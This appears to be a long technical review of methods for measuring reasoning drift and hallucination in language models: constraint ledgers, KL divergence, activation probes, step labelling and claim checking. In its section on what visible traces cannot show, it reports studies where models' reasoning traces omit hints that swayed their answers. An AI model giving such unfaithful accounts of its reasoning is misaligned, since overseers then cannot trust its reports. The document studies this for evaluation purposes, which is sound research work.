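| gpt-oss-120b | 2,117 | 2,115 | 2 |

Drift therefore makes up 98 to 100% of the remaining errors. Accuracy also dropped steeply as conversations went on. With repair, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 93% at turn one to 40% at turn ten. Kawada concludes that models rarely contradict themselves after structured feedback but do forget earlier commitments.

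The benchmark's design makes the near absence of contradictions much less surprising. Its generator accepts a new constraint only if the whole set still has a solution, so a correctly recorded ledger always has one. A contradiction can arise only from faulty recording, and Kawada attributes the larger number of contradictions for Qwen3-32B to "aggressive constraint extraction". The extraction prompt also covers only constraints that the user has just introduced, not the model's own claims, so the ledger can't show how often a model contradicts itself.

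Faulty recording can also leave a ledger that is wrong but still has a solution. Suppose the user says Bob is not on Tuesday, but the extractor writes "Bob is not on Wednesday". A model that correctly puts Bob on Wednesday conflicts with the ledger. A model that puts Bob on Tuesday breaks the user's constraint but satisfies the ledger, so its wrong answer is neither drift nor contradiction. Kawada judges correctness against the user's real constraints and has a third category for other errors, which would include this one. That category is empty for all four models, across 11,366 wrong answers. Either the extractor never lost a constraint that mattered, or Kawada counts any wrong answer as drift if the ledger has a solution.

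The other figures don't show which explanation is right. For gpt-oss-20b, Kawada lists 2,402 turns on which an answer conflicted with the ledger. A third of these ended with a correct answer, which leaves about 1,600 wrong answers, fewer than the 1,774 classed as drift. If the list covers only first attempts, the difference might come from answers that first conflicted with the ledger during a retry. Kawada doesn't report how accurate the extraction was, so we can't tell from the headline percentage how often the model broke a commitment and how often the commitment was recorded wrongly.

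A broken constraint can also be a new one. At turn one there are no earlier commitments to forget, yet Qwen3-8B was wrong on 28% of problems, and the drift count includes all its errors. In one of Kawada's transcripts, Qwen3-8B broke both a constraint it had just been given and an earlier commitment. At turn two, the user said that Charlie must not sit next to Frank, and the model immediately gave them adjacent seats. At turn four, it moved Karen out of seat three, where the user had placed her at turn one.

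Even there, forgetting is not the only possible cause. Twelve constraints are harder to satisfy than two, and Kawada did not test the models with all the constraints in one message. Another method offers a partial test by putting the ledger in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to remember it. With the ledger, accuracy fell from 52.1% to 50.0% for gpt-oss-120b and rose from 51.8% to 53.7% for gpt-oss-20b. The ledger helped more in long conversations, where gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of its turn-one accuracy at turn ten, compared with 30% without it. Forgetting may explain part of the decline, but most of the decline remained when the constraints were in the prompt. Kawada suggests that the ledger also took up space the models needed for reasoning, which could hide some of its benefit.

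Most of these problems can be fixed without changing the definition. Kawada proposes listing the individual constraints that an answer breaks:

Vₜ = {c in Lₜ : c and Φ(Aₜ) together have no solution}

If the evaluator also records when the user introduced each constraint, drift can be defined as breaking a constraint from an earlier turn. Using the true constraints instead of the extracted ones would keep errors in recording them out of the count. Testing a version of each problem with all the constraints in one message would show how much of the decline is due to the problem's difficulty.

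### Distance from a reference model

A ledger suits puzzles, but many conversations have goals that are hard to write as logical constraints. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, avoid the need for one by comparing the model with another model. Both receive the same conversation, and the reference model, GPT-4.1, also has the user's original goal. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their probabilities for the next token:

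Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) ln(qₜ(y) / pₜ(y))

The sum is over the possible tokens *y*, where qₜ and pₜ are the test and reference models' probabilities at turn *t*. Dₜ is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. It grows as the test model gives higher probability to tokens that are unlikely under the reference model.

Dongre and colleagues used this to question the common assumption that drift keeps building up as a conversation gets longer. They describe its course with a recurrence:

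Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is a systematic tendency to rise or fall, η is random variation and δ is the effect of an intervention, such as reminding the model of its goal. If large divergences tend to shrink and small ones tend to grow, D should settle around an equilibrium. To estimate it, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes between turns:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise

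The expected change is zero at the equilibrium, D = −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the equilibrium was 20.4. With reminders, the estimated equilibrium fell to 17.6.

These estimates appear to come from an eight-turn rewriting task. The model had to keep a passage to three formal bullet points within a word limit, while the user made requests such as a more conversational style and then a personal anecdote. In ordinary conversation, a model that became chattier would be following the user's request. Here it counts as drift because the conflict policy gives priority to the original constraints. Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift levels off and that reminders reliably reduce it.

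The equilibrium estimates support this only weakly. With reminders, the estimate fell for LLaMA-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for LLaMA-3.1-70B. The negative slopes also don't show that anything pulls a model back towards its goal. Suppose the divergence at each turn were a random draw around an average of 15, unrelated to the turn before. It would usually fall after a high value and rise after a low one, because the next draw would probably be closer to the average. The fitted slope would be about −1 and the "equilibrium" about 15, which is close to the results for LLaMA-3.1-70B, where the slopes were −1.05 and −1.01.

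The estimate of 17.6 has a further problem, because its slope is −2.44. Subtracting the equilibrium D* from both sides of the fitted equation, and leaving out the noise, gives:

Dₜ₊₁ − D* = (1 + b)(Dₜ − D*)

The fitted line, with b = −2.44, is probably unreliable because there were too few data. Eight turns give only seven changes, and all the rank correlations the paper reports are values that seven points can produce. Taken literally, the line would mean that each departure from equilibrium leads to one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so divergence would swing more and more widely.

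Dongre and colleagues have better evidence for reminders from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the test model played the customer. A customer's profile might include an instruction not to reveal its date of birth. Reminders at turns four and seven reduced average divergence by 6 to 12% for all three models tested. A model judge also rated the responses as closer to the customer's goal, with average scores rising by about half a point or more on a five-point scale.

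A lower divergence is harder to interpret, because the measure includes differences in style as well as substance. Suppose the reference model begins a reply with "Certainly" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and the test model does the reverse. The divergence at that token is 1.76, though nothing important has changed. Suppose the next token determines which train the model recommends. The reference model gives the right train a probability of 90% and the wrong one 10%, while the test model gives them 60% and 40%. The divergence is only 0.31, even though the test model is four times as likely to recommend the wrong train.

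GPT-4.1 is also only one possible standard, as Dongre and colleagues acknowledge. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) also uses expected KL divergence, but measures it from human language. A model that reasoned correctly in a private shorthand would score badly on that measure. The two papers therefore study different things, and a KL figure means little unless the reader knows what reference was used.

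### How divergence can level off while accuracy collapses

Dongre and colleagues found that drift levelled off within eight turns, while Kawada found that accuracy fell by more than half over ten turns. They used different tasks and models, so the results don't conflict. Both patterns could also appear in the same conversation, because a correct answer in DRIFT-BENCH has to satisfy every constraint.

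A small, constant risk adds up over many constraints, as it does over many claims in a long answer. If a model always has an independent 5% chance of breaking each constraint, 95% of its answers are correct with one constraint but only 54% with 12. An evaluator who plots correct answers will therefore see a sharp drop, even though the share of broken constraints stays flat.

This simple model accounts for much of Kawada's result. If gpt-oss-120b's 7% error rate at turn one also applied to the new constraints at each later turn, its accuracy at turn ten would be 0.93¹⁰, or 48%, against the observed 40%. For Qwen3-8B, the same calculation gives 4%, against an observed 6%. Kawada argues that the steep decline suggests more than a fixed chance of error for each new constraint. gpt-oss-120b may have worsened somewhat, but a model can produce nearly all of the decline without getting worse at respecting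 each constraint. The comparison is rough because the constraints in a puzzle interact, so errors are unlikely to be independent.

KL divergence can stay flat for other reasons too. The reference model receives the same growing conversation and may also start to fail to follow the same constraint, so the two models' predictions stay similar and the divergence stays low. And if the measure averages over a hundred-word reply, the choice between "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" barely affects it because only one word differs.

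### The state of the trace so far

Comparing whole answers turn by turn can't show where a single piece of reasoning went wrong. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, try to detect this while the model is still writing. They treat each sentence as a step and give it two labels. The *step-level* label records whether the sentence introduces something incorrect or unsupported. The *prefix-level* label records whether the reasoning up to that point has gone wrong as a whole, and it can change back if the model corrects itself. The traveller's train journey shows how they differ:

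| Sentence | Step-level | Prefix-level |
|---|---|---|
| The journey takes two hours. | wrong | wrong |
| Two hours after 12:30 is 14:30. | sound | wrong |
| But the timetable says three hours, so the 12:30 arrives at 15:30. | sound | sound |

The second sentence is true, but it continues a calculation that began with a false premise. A checker would miss this if it looked at each sentence separately, and would miss the correction if it treated every error as permanent.

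Lu and colleagues collected traces containing about 202,000 sentences from three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using multi-step questions. For the LLaMA model, 38.8% of sentences were labeled "wrong" at the step level and 59.0% at the prefix level. For a DeepSeek reasoning model, the figures were 13.7% and 27.6%. The prefix-level rates are higher because one error can affect many later sentences.

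The researchers then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict the labels from the network's internal activations. For each sentence, they average the activations for its tokens, giving the last token about 2.7 times the weight of the first because later tokens can carry information from earlier ones. One probe uses this average to score the sentence. A second uses the average and that score to judge the trace so far. Neither requires the model to generate extra text, but both need access to its activations, so they can't be used on models available only through a company's interface.

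Lu and colleagues evaluate the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen wrong item above a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 50%. The step-level probe reached 87 to 93%, depending on the model. The prefix-level probe reached about 87 to 88% over all sentences, but its AUC at the end of the trace was 72.7% for LLaMA, 81.1% for Qwen and 92.2% for DeepSeek.

At the end of the trace, the probe correctly classified 78.0% of LLaMA's traces. But 73.5% of LLaMA's final answers were wrong, so a detector that called every trace wrong would have done almost as well. The result for DeepSeek is much stronger, at 87.5% compared with about 52% for always guessing the more common label. In LLaMA's traces, the step-level probes also missed most errors near the beginning, which is where a warning would be most useful. They caught only about a third of the wrong sentences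 in the first third of the traces, but more than 80% in the last third.

The labels are a more serious concern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned them after Lu and colleagues told it whether the final answer was right. For incorrect answers, it had to find where the reasoning went wrong, and for correct answers, it had to check whether the trace had corrected itself. The researchers then discarded every trace whose last prefix-level label didn't match the correctness of the answer. People reviewed 5% of the remaining traces and agreed with the labels more than 96% of the time, but this review couldn't reveal problems with the discarded traces.

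As a result, the last prefix-level label only records whether the answer is right. The response that recommended the correct 11:30 train invented its reason, that the 12:30 ran only on weekdays, but the filter would remove it unless its last label was "sound". Such cases may not be rare, since Puduppully and colleagues found an invalid trace behind almost a third of the correct answers on their hardest problems. A probe trained on Lu and colleagues' labels could become good at predicting wrong answers and still miss ungrounded reasoning that ends in a right answer. The step-level labels are less closely tied to the answer, but a labeller who knows that the answer is wrong may find fault with steps they would otherwise have passed.

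Lu and colleagues also observe that the prefix-level score rises quickly after an error and falls only after several sound steps. They take this as evidence about how hallucination develops, but their training method may be partly responsible. It includes the penalty

Σ max(0, sₜ − pₜ)² sₜ²

where sₜ is the step-level score and pₜ the prefix-level score. The penalty applies when the prefix-level score is below the step-level score, but never when it is above. This pushes the probe to react to errors without pushing it equally hard to recognise recovery. Evaluators would need to compare the probe with the labels after each correction to find out how much of the delay belongs to the reasoning.

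### Where correct facts give way to wrong ones

An older and simpler method looks only at the order of correct and incorrect facts. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, had LLaMA2-70B write 500 biographies and used an automatic checker to compare each fact with Wikipedia. To score a biography, they split its list of facts after every possible position *k*:

SD(k) = ½ × (share of the first k facts that are supported + share of the remaining facts that are unsupported)

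The highest value is the *semantic drift* score, and the position that gives it is the drift point. In one example, 88% of the facts before the split are supported and 78% of those after it are not, for a score of 0.83. The average for LLaMA2-70B was 0.78, and the other models tested had similar scores.

Spataru and colleagues expect a score of about 0.5 when correct and incorrect facts are mixed together, but choosing the best split raises the score even when the order is random. Suppose a biography has ten facts, of which the first and three others scattered through the text are correct. Splitting after the first fact gives ½ × (1 + 6/9), or 0.83, the same score as in their example. Evaluators can limit this effect by ruling out splits close to either end. In a more informative test, which shuffled the facts and recalculated the score, more than 40% of the biographies had a high score that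 chance was unlikely to explain.

Stopping each biography at its drift point raised the share of correct facts from 44.6% to 81.7%, but it also removed 58% of the correct facts. Nobody could do this in real use, because finding the drift point requires knowing which facts are correct. The method also suits biographies better than reasoning. A wrong birthplace doesn't make the next sentence about someone's career wrong, whereas a wrong journey time affects every later calculation that uses it. Still, Spataru and colleagues measure truth, which avoids a weakness they identify in earlier definitions of semantic drift. Those definitions relied on self-consistency and would have missed drift in plausible, flowing text.

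### Change between successive outputs

Jamshidi's measure has the same weakness as those earlier definitions. It compares an output yₜ with the one before it:

Dₜ = d(yₜ, yₜ₋₁)

The distance *d* is calculated from a numerical representation of each text's meaning. Jamshidi studied groups of six models that read one another's answers and revised their own over five rounds. A distance near zero means that a model has settled on an answer, but Jamshidi points out that the group may have settled on a shared false belief. A single model that wrongly answers two hours every time also scores zero, and its score rises if it corrects the answer to three hours, because the distance measures how much an answer changes and not whether the change is an improvement.

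In *Temporal Instability Phases Precede Reasoning Failure in Generative Models*, Pendyala tested whether an instability score could at least warn of failure. The score combines recent failures on five checks, including factual grounding and readiness to revise. In the setting with the largest effect, a failure of any kind was 58% more likely within the next five turns when the score was high than when it was low. That figure comes from 542 turns in only 22 conversations. In the other ten settings, the increase ranged from 11% to 50%. The score did not significantly predict hallucination in any of them.

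### Which definition to use

The definitions give different verdicts on the same behaviour:

| Behaviour | Breaks a commitment | Far from the reference model | Last prefix-level label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts Bob on Tuesday at turn four | yes | only if the reference model avoids Tuesday | wrong |
| Becomes chattier but keeps every constraint | no | yes, if the reference model stays formal | sound |
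| Invents a weekday-only train but picks the right one | no | only if the reference model is unlikely to invent it | sound |

Broken commitments are the best starting point for reasoning that stays fluent but departs from its premises. The evaluator can point to the exact commitment and the statement that breaks it, which is not possible with a KL figure or a probe's score. Besides user constraints, the ledger should include facts from the supplied evidence and conclusions that the model has already accepted. "Every journey takes three hours" would then be an entry, and a later calculation with a two-hour journey would break it. The weekday-only train would break nothing, because no entry concerns weekdays, so that response contains a hallucination but has not drifted.

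A wider ledger also needs a way to withdraw entries. Kawada's ledger only grows, which works because the user in DRIFT-BENCH never takes anything back. Real users change their minds, and a good reasoner sometimes has to give up an earlier conclusion. If the user says at turn five that Bob can do Tuesdays after all, the evaluator should mark the old entry as withdrawn, or a correct answer will count as drift. If the model abandons one of its own conclusions, the evaluator has to check whether it openly corrected the conclusion or just stopped following it.

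## Labelling a reasoning trace step by step

A broken commitment shows that a trace went wrong. To repair the trace, an evaluator must also find where the fault began, what kind of fault it was and which later steps relied on it. Yu and colleagues propose a record for this purpose with five fields, which in plain terms are premise error, inference error, propagation, contradiction between answer and trace, and breach of a release policy. Each field is marked as confirmed, ruled out or unknown. This record separates a fault from the steps that inherit it, while prefix-level labels mark whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong.

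### The order of work

1. Divide the trace into numbered steps, ideally with one claim or operation in each.
2. Check what each step takes as given against the reference. If a starting point is false or unsupported, record a premise error.
3. Check whether the step follows from the material it uses, even if that material is wrong. If it doesn't, record an inference error. "The journey takes two hours, so the 12:30 arrives at 14:30" contains a premise error but no inference error, because 14:30 does follow from two hours.
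4. For each confirmed error, look for later steps that depend on it and record propagation. A step that merely comes after the error or repeats its wording doesn't count. If the model writes down a wrong value and then drops it, nothing has propagated.
5. Compare the answer with the visible steps and record any contradiction.
6. Write "unknown" wherever the evidence can't settle a field.

The fifth field applies only if someone has set a release policy in advance, such as a rule that a program must recalculate every number before the user receives it. Releasing a correct answer still breaks that rule if nobody ran the program.

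Evaluators need to account for unknown entries when they add up the results. Suppose 20 of 100 traces have a confirmed premise error, 60 have none and 20 are undecided. The true share with a premise error is between 20% and 40%. Counting the undecided traces as free of premise errors gives 20%, and leaving them out gives 25%, but neither figure shows the range. Unknown entries can also make the position of the first error uncertain. Yu and colleagues mark the earliest confirmed premise or inference error, but the actual first error may be earlier if a previous step is undecided.

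### Two wrong answers that need different repairs

In Yu and colleagues' first case, the question asks for the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. The easy method is to replace each factor with its own remainder. Since 33 × 31 = 1023, those remainders are 1, 24, 27 and 30, and

1 × 24 × 27 × 30 = 19,440 = 33 × 589 + 3

The correct answer is therefore 3. At step three the model wrote that 1024 leaves a remainder of 29. It also got the other three remainders wrong, multiplied the wrong values together and answered 27.

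The trace has no premise error, because the model took the right numbers from the question. The remainder of 29 is an inference error, and the products that use it count as propagation. The answer agrees with the trace, so it passes a consistency check.

Fixing only the first error would not correct the answer. If the model's multiplications were otherwise right, replacing 29 with 1 would change its answer from 27 to 18, because the other wrong remainders would still be in the product. Someone has to recheck all four remainders and then redo the products.

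The second case is a puzzle about which of three statements, I, II and III, are enough to identify a two-digit number. Steps two to seven correctly show that I and II together give 43, and that I and III do too. In step eight, the model then treats II and III as sufficient. This is an inference error, because both state only that the first digit exceeds the second by one, which is true of nine numbers from 10 to 98. No later step uses this conclusion. Separately, the option the model chose contradicts its correct results from the earlier steps.

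An evaluator who looks only at the answers would mark both cases wrong and learn nothing about how to repair them. In the second case, much of the reasoning is usable, and the evaluator should check how the model got from its results to the option it chose. Correcting only step eight might not change the wrong choice.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

The labels depend on how the evaluator divides the trace. The response that recommended the 12:30 train is an example. If we treat the recommendation as the answer, the trace is: "The journey takes two hours, so the 12:30 train arrives at 14:30. The walk adds twenty minutes, so you would reach the meeting at 14:50, with ten minutes to spare."

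| Division | Steps | Original error | Propagation only | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Single claims | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The share of steps that introduce an error in the same text is 100%, 50% or 20%, depending on how the text is divided. Treating the passage as one step also hides the propagation, since there is no later step to inherit the error. Lu and colleagues divided traces into sentences, while Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, divided them into paragraphs. Error rates per sentence aren't comparable with error rates per paragraph.

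In the last row, the claim that the walk adds twenty minutes is sound. It comes straight after the wrong arrival time but depends only on the question, so an evaluator who assumes that every step depends on the previous one would wrongly mark it as propagation. An evaluator can also miss propagation, because a trace can leave out a step it relied on or derive the same result in two ways. If the evaluator finds no link between an error and a later step in such a trace, propagation is unknown rather than ruled out.

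Some of this work can be automated. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that turns traces from logic puzzles into checkable graphs of claims and the dependencies between them. Puzzles suit this approach because their rules are explicit, whereas in ordinary prose someone still has to decide what counts as a claim.

### How well annotators agree

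Yu and colleagues had two annotators label 48 traces. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was lowest for premise errors (0.65) and highest for propagation (0.86). Premise errors may have been the hardest to agree on because the annotator has to decide what the task allowed the model to assume. The annotators agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none, in 41 of the 48 traces.

The annotators agreed perfectly on contradictions between answer and trace (kappa = 1), but they found only four. If one annotator had missed one of these, kappa would have fallen to 0.85.

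The study does not validate the division into steps or the proposed links between them. The high agreement on propagation should therefore be treated with caution, since two people can agree by accepting the same mistaken link. The study also provides no evidence about the policy field, because none of the traces came with a policy.

Other studies report higher and lower agreement, partly because they measured it differently. Both worked cases come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which two experts judged whether each trace was faithful to the model's own reasoning. Their kappa ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across four subjects. But they had first discussed their disagreements, and they discarded the cases they couldn't resolve, whereas Yu and colleagues measured agreement before discussion.

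Labelling is harder in expert subjects. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had two people judge whole analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. Even with the reference answer, their kappa was only 0.56. A jury of three language models received the same material for analyses by three different models, and its kappa with the human labels was between 0.16 and 0.29. The jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

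In one of the analyses the model jury accepted, a model claimed that null characters inside a text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. But the function that measured the text and those that copied it all stop at the first null character, so the copy couldn't overflow the memory reserved for it. Both human annotators rejected the analysis. A jury this weak can't replace people in labelling such traces.

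### Sound deductions from an invented graph

A model can introduce a premise error even when the question contains everything it needs. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, studied this with graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines called edges. The model must colour the points so that no two joined points share a colour, or report that this is impossible. In a second version, the points are people at a party who don't want to wear the same colour shirt as any of their friends.

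Suppose Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan stand in a ring, each is friends only with the two people beside them, and friends must wear different shirt colours. Only two colours are available, which is enough if they alternate around the ring. If a model invents a friendship between Ann and Cat, then Ann, Ben and Cat are all friends with one another and need three colours. The model concludes that the task is impossible, which follows logically from the invented friendship. An annotator should record a premise error for the friendship and propagation for the conclusion, but no inference error and no contradiction.

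Heyman and Zylberberg used 500 graphs with eight points and four colours, of which 306 had a solution. They gave each graph to the models five times in each version, and the prompt listed every edge. The models included DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which are now several generations old. For almost all the models, most errors were answers of "impossible" for graphs that had a solution.

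The researchers then used a program to find invented edges in the responses and checked its findings by hand. For each false "impossible" answer, they asked whether it would have been right if the invented edges had been real. That was true of 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 such answers in the mathematical version and 15 of Gemini's 16 in the party version. For Grok 3 Mini Beta on its low-effort setting, it was true of only 17 of 143 in the mathematical version, so most of that model's errors probably had other causes.

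These counts are approximate minimums because the search could miss some invented edges. The check also covered only the conclusion. If "impossible" would have been right for the invented graph, the deductions may have been sound, but nobody checked them all. Heyman and Zylberberg didn't look for edges that models had *forgotten*, because omissions are harder to identify from a text than inventions. Any annotator will have the same difficulty. Many traces with invented edges also ended in correct answers, sometimes because the model noticed its mistake. Those traces contain a premise error, but if the model dropped the edge before using it, the error did not propagate.

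With the points numbered from 0 to 7, the models most often invented the edge between 6 and 7. Heyman and Zylberberg used this to test whether invented edges caused wrong answers, without relying on the traces. They made 400 solvable graphs that would become unsolvable if the edge between 6 and 7 were added. For comparison, they made another 400 solvable graphs with the same numbers of edges. Each of these would also become unsolvable if a particular missing edge were added, but that edge was not necessarily the one between 6 and 7.

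Almost all the models made more errors on the comparison graphs than on the ordinary solvable ones, and still more on the targeted graphs. This pattern is better evidence of cause than the text of the traces. Renumbering the points of the targeted graphs would be an even stricter test, because it would move the critical edge away from 6 and 7 without changing the difficulty.

The error predates reasoning models. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 checked graph colourings for mistakes. It typically picked two points of the same colour and wrongly reported that an edge joined them.

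### What a visible trace cannot show

All these labels describe only the text. Even if an annotator rules out a contradiction between the trace and the answer, the model may have reached the answer in another way. Testing process faithfulness requires changing something that could influence the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, they found that when a hint had influenced the answer, only 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's contained an acknowledgement of it.

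Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong option. One hint cited a Stanford professor who favoured that option, and another told the model that it had chosen the option in an earlier conversation. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as an influence and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the trace acknowledged it.

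Excluding one hint that only reordered the options, there were 10,276 such switches, and in 69.7% of them the trace acknowledged the hint. By model, the share ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the hint types, it was lowest for the hint about an earlier conversation, at 35.5%.

The rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Sonnet judged whether each trace relied on the hint. A second method counted any trace with a telltale phrase, such as a mention of what the professor believed, as acknowledging the hint, and sent only the rest to a panel of model judges. This raised the overall rate to 82.6% and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. Many traces apparently mentioned the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. By Sonnet's judgement, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, far above the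 39% in the earlier study. The difference isn't evidence of improvement, because Young's hints were more explicit and the criterion was broader.

Some switches may also have happened by chance, since each model answered each question only once without a hint. Reordering the options produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs, so chance probably explains few of the switches overall. It could explain a larger share of the switches produced by the hint about an earlier conversation, because there were only 650 of them.

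The hinted options were wrong, so a trace that argued for one had to contain a false premise or an invalid inference. A careful annotator could find that step but could not discover that the hint had prompted it. If a hint points to the right option, every step may be true and valid, and the annotator would have no error to record.

Boppana and colleagues tested whether models keep reasoning after they have settled on an answer. At successive points in a trace, they predicted the final answer from the model's internal activations, and they also cut the trace short and made the model answer. They compared both methods with a third, in which another model read the text so far and reported whether the reasoning had reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the first two methods could often identify the final answer from the start, well before it was apparent in the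 text. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the model was using the written reasoning to reach its answer. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS.

The steps a model writes after it has settled on an answer can still be true, and some may be genuine checks. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost entirely in responses where the model's internal confidence shifted a lot.

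Examining a model's activations doesn't easily settle the question either. Li and colleagues fed a model's security analyses back into it and trained classifiers to detect from its activations which reasoning steps the text contained. The classifiers worked well, but so did others that used only the text. The activations may simply have reflected the text the model was rereading. The researchers then removed the activation pattern associated with identifying a vulnerability, which changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. The difference is suggestive, but the sample is small.

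Shen and colleagues' experts tried to judge process faithfulness by reading the traces. They labelled 185 of 790 traces with correct answers as unfaithful, and 189 of 393 traces with wrong answers as faithful. A trace with a wrong answer can in principle be faithful, because it can accurately describe bad reasoning. But the experts couldn't observe how the models had reached their answers, so they relied on signs in the text, most often skipped steps. A skipped step looks the same in the text whether or not the model computed it. Shen and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether these signs match what happens inside the model. Until that is tested, their labels are better evidence of how convincing an explanation is than of how the model reached its answer.

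### Full traces, summaries and answers alone

Many evaluators never receive the full trace. Yu and colleagues compare three views of the remainder problem, using a made-up summary that mentions modular arithmetic and a result of 27:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Full trace | Summary | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 27 the right answer? | no | no | no |
| Where is the first confirmed error? | step three | unknown | unknown |
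| Did later steps reuse it? | yes | unknown | unknown |
| Does the answer agree with the reasoning? | yes | only with what the summary includes | unknown |

The first row is the same in every column because anyone can recalculate the answer from the question. An evaluator who can't see the trace can therefore still catch a wrong answer, but can't find the step to repair. Yu and colleagues leave open whether finding that step is worth the extra cost.

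Li and colleagues warn that a summary can also mislead, because it may omit the model's doubts, backtracking and corrections, make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add unsupported claims. If a summary contains a false premise, the evaluator can't tell whether the premise came from the original reasoning or from the summariser. The evaluator should therefore record the error under the summary and mark the corresponding field for the trace as unknown.

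The answer text can leave out even more. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answer texts. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Full traces are often unavailable for commercial models. *Beyond Training* (2026) checked providers' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI supplied summaries rather than raw traces. Anthropic offered settings for full, summarised or omitted reasoning, with "omitted" the default for its Fable and Mythos models. Summaries can also be empty. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, OpenAI's models used between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens of hidden reasoning on average, depending on the prompt, but the summaries were empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases under the three prompts. The researchers decided that they had nothing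 reliable to score, so they evaluated only the final answers.

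## Checking claims against outside evidence

An evaluator who receives only an answer can still check whether its claims are true. The standard procedure, which also works on reasoning traces, is to split the text into atomic claims, look for evidence on each one, label each claim supported, contradicted or unknown, and combine the labels into a score.

Suppose an evaluator applies it to the response that rejected the traveller's 12:30 train because it "runs only on weekdays". With the question and the timetable as evidence, the labels are:

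| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| The 12:30 runs only on weekdays | unknown |
| The meeting is on a Saturday | unknown |
| The 11:30 arrives at 14:30 | supported |
| Arriving at 14:30 leaves time for the walk | supported |

The evidence supports half the claims and contradicts none. The response scores 50% if we measure the share of supported claims, but a perfect 0% if we measure the share of contradicted claims, even though its main reason is invented.

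Four of the five claims in the two-hour plan are false, but three of those four follow from the wrong journey time. A claim-level score measures how many false claims reach the reader, which can be far more than the number of mistakes the model made.

### From search extracts to full documents

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) helped make atomic claims the usual unit for checking long texts. It reports the share of a text's claims supported by a chosen source, such as Wikipedia. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei et al., 2024), replaces the fixed source with Google Search. For each claim, a language model writes a query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim.

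According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), most researchers still use SAFE, but its search tool returns only short extracts from each page. If the evidence is in a table or footnote, SAFE may label a true claim unsupported. It may also accept a false claim because an extract contains an ambiguous phrase.

Fan and colleagues built a checker that reads the documents. They tell the model under test to cite a source for its factual claims, and another model extracts each claim together with its citation. The checker then works in four steps:

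1. A planning model writes search queries and collects five candidate sources per round. It stops when it judges the evidence sufficient, or after five rounds.
2. In each round the checker opens a few of the sources, typically up to two web pages and one PDF.
3. It cuts the documents into blocks and keeps those most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judging model decides whether the reference is genuine and whether its content supports the claim. If either test fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. If the judging model can't decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

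In one example, a model cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and says the set covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but the model describes its content wrongly, because SimpleQA was designed to use questions whose answers don't change over time. An evaluator who checked only that the paper exists would miss this error.

To test the checker, two postgraduate students labelled just over 120 claims from ten responses about research papers, which took about ten hours. The students agreed on 92.5% of the decisions about content. The checker agreed with their consensus on 87.9%, an OpenAI model with web search on 84.9%, and SAFE on 81.8%. The gap between the checker and the OpenAI model is about four claims, which is weak evidence that the checker is more accurate. However, the checker cost only about a third as much as the OpenAI model.

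These figures also include agreement by chance. If the checker and the students each rejected 75% of the claims, they would agree on 62.5% by chance, and 87.9% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.68. Checking errors matter more as models improve. If a checker wrongly rejects 12% of sound claims, a model that never hallucinates would have a measured hallucination rate of 12%.

### How each stage can fail

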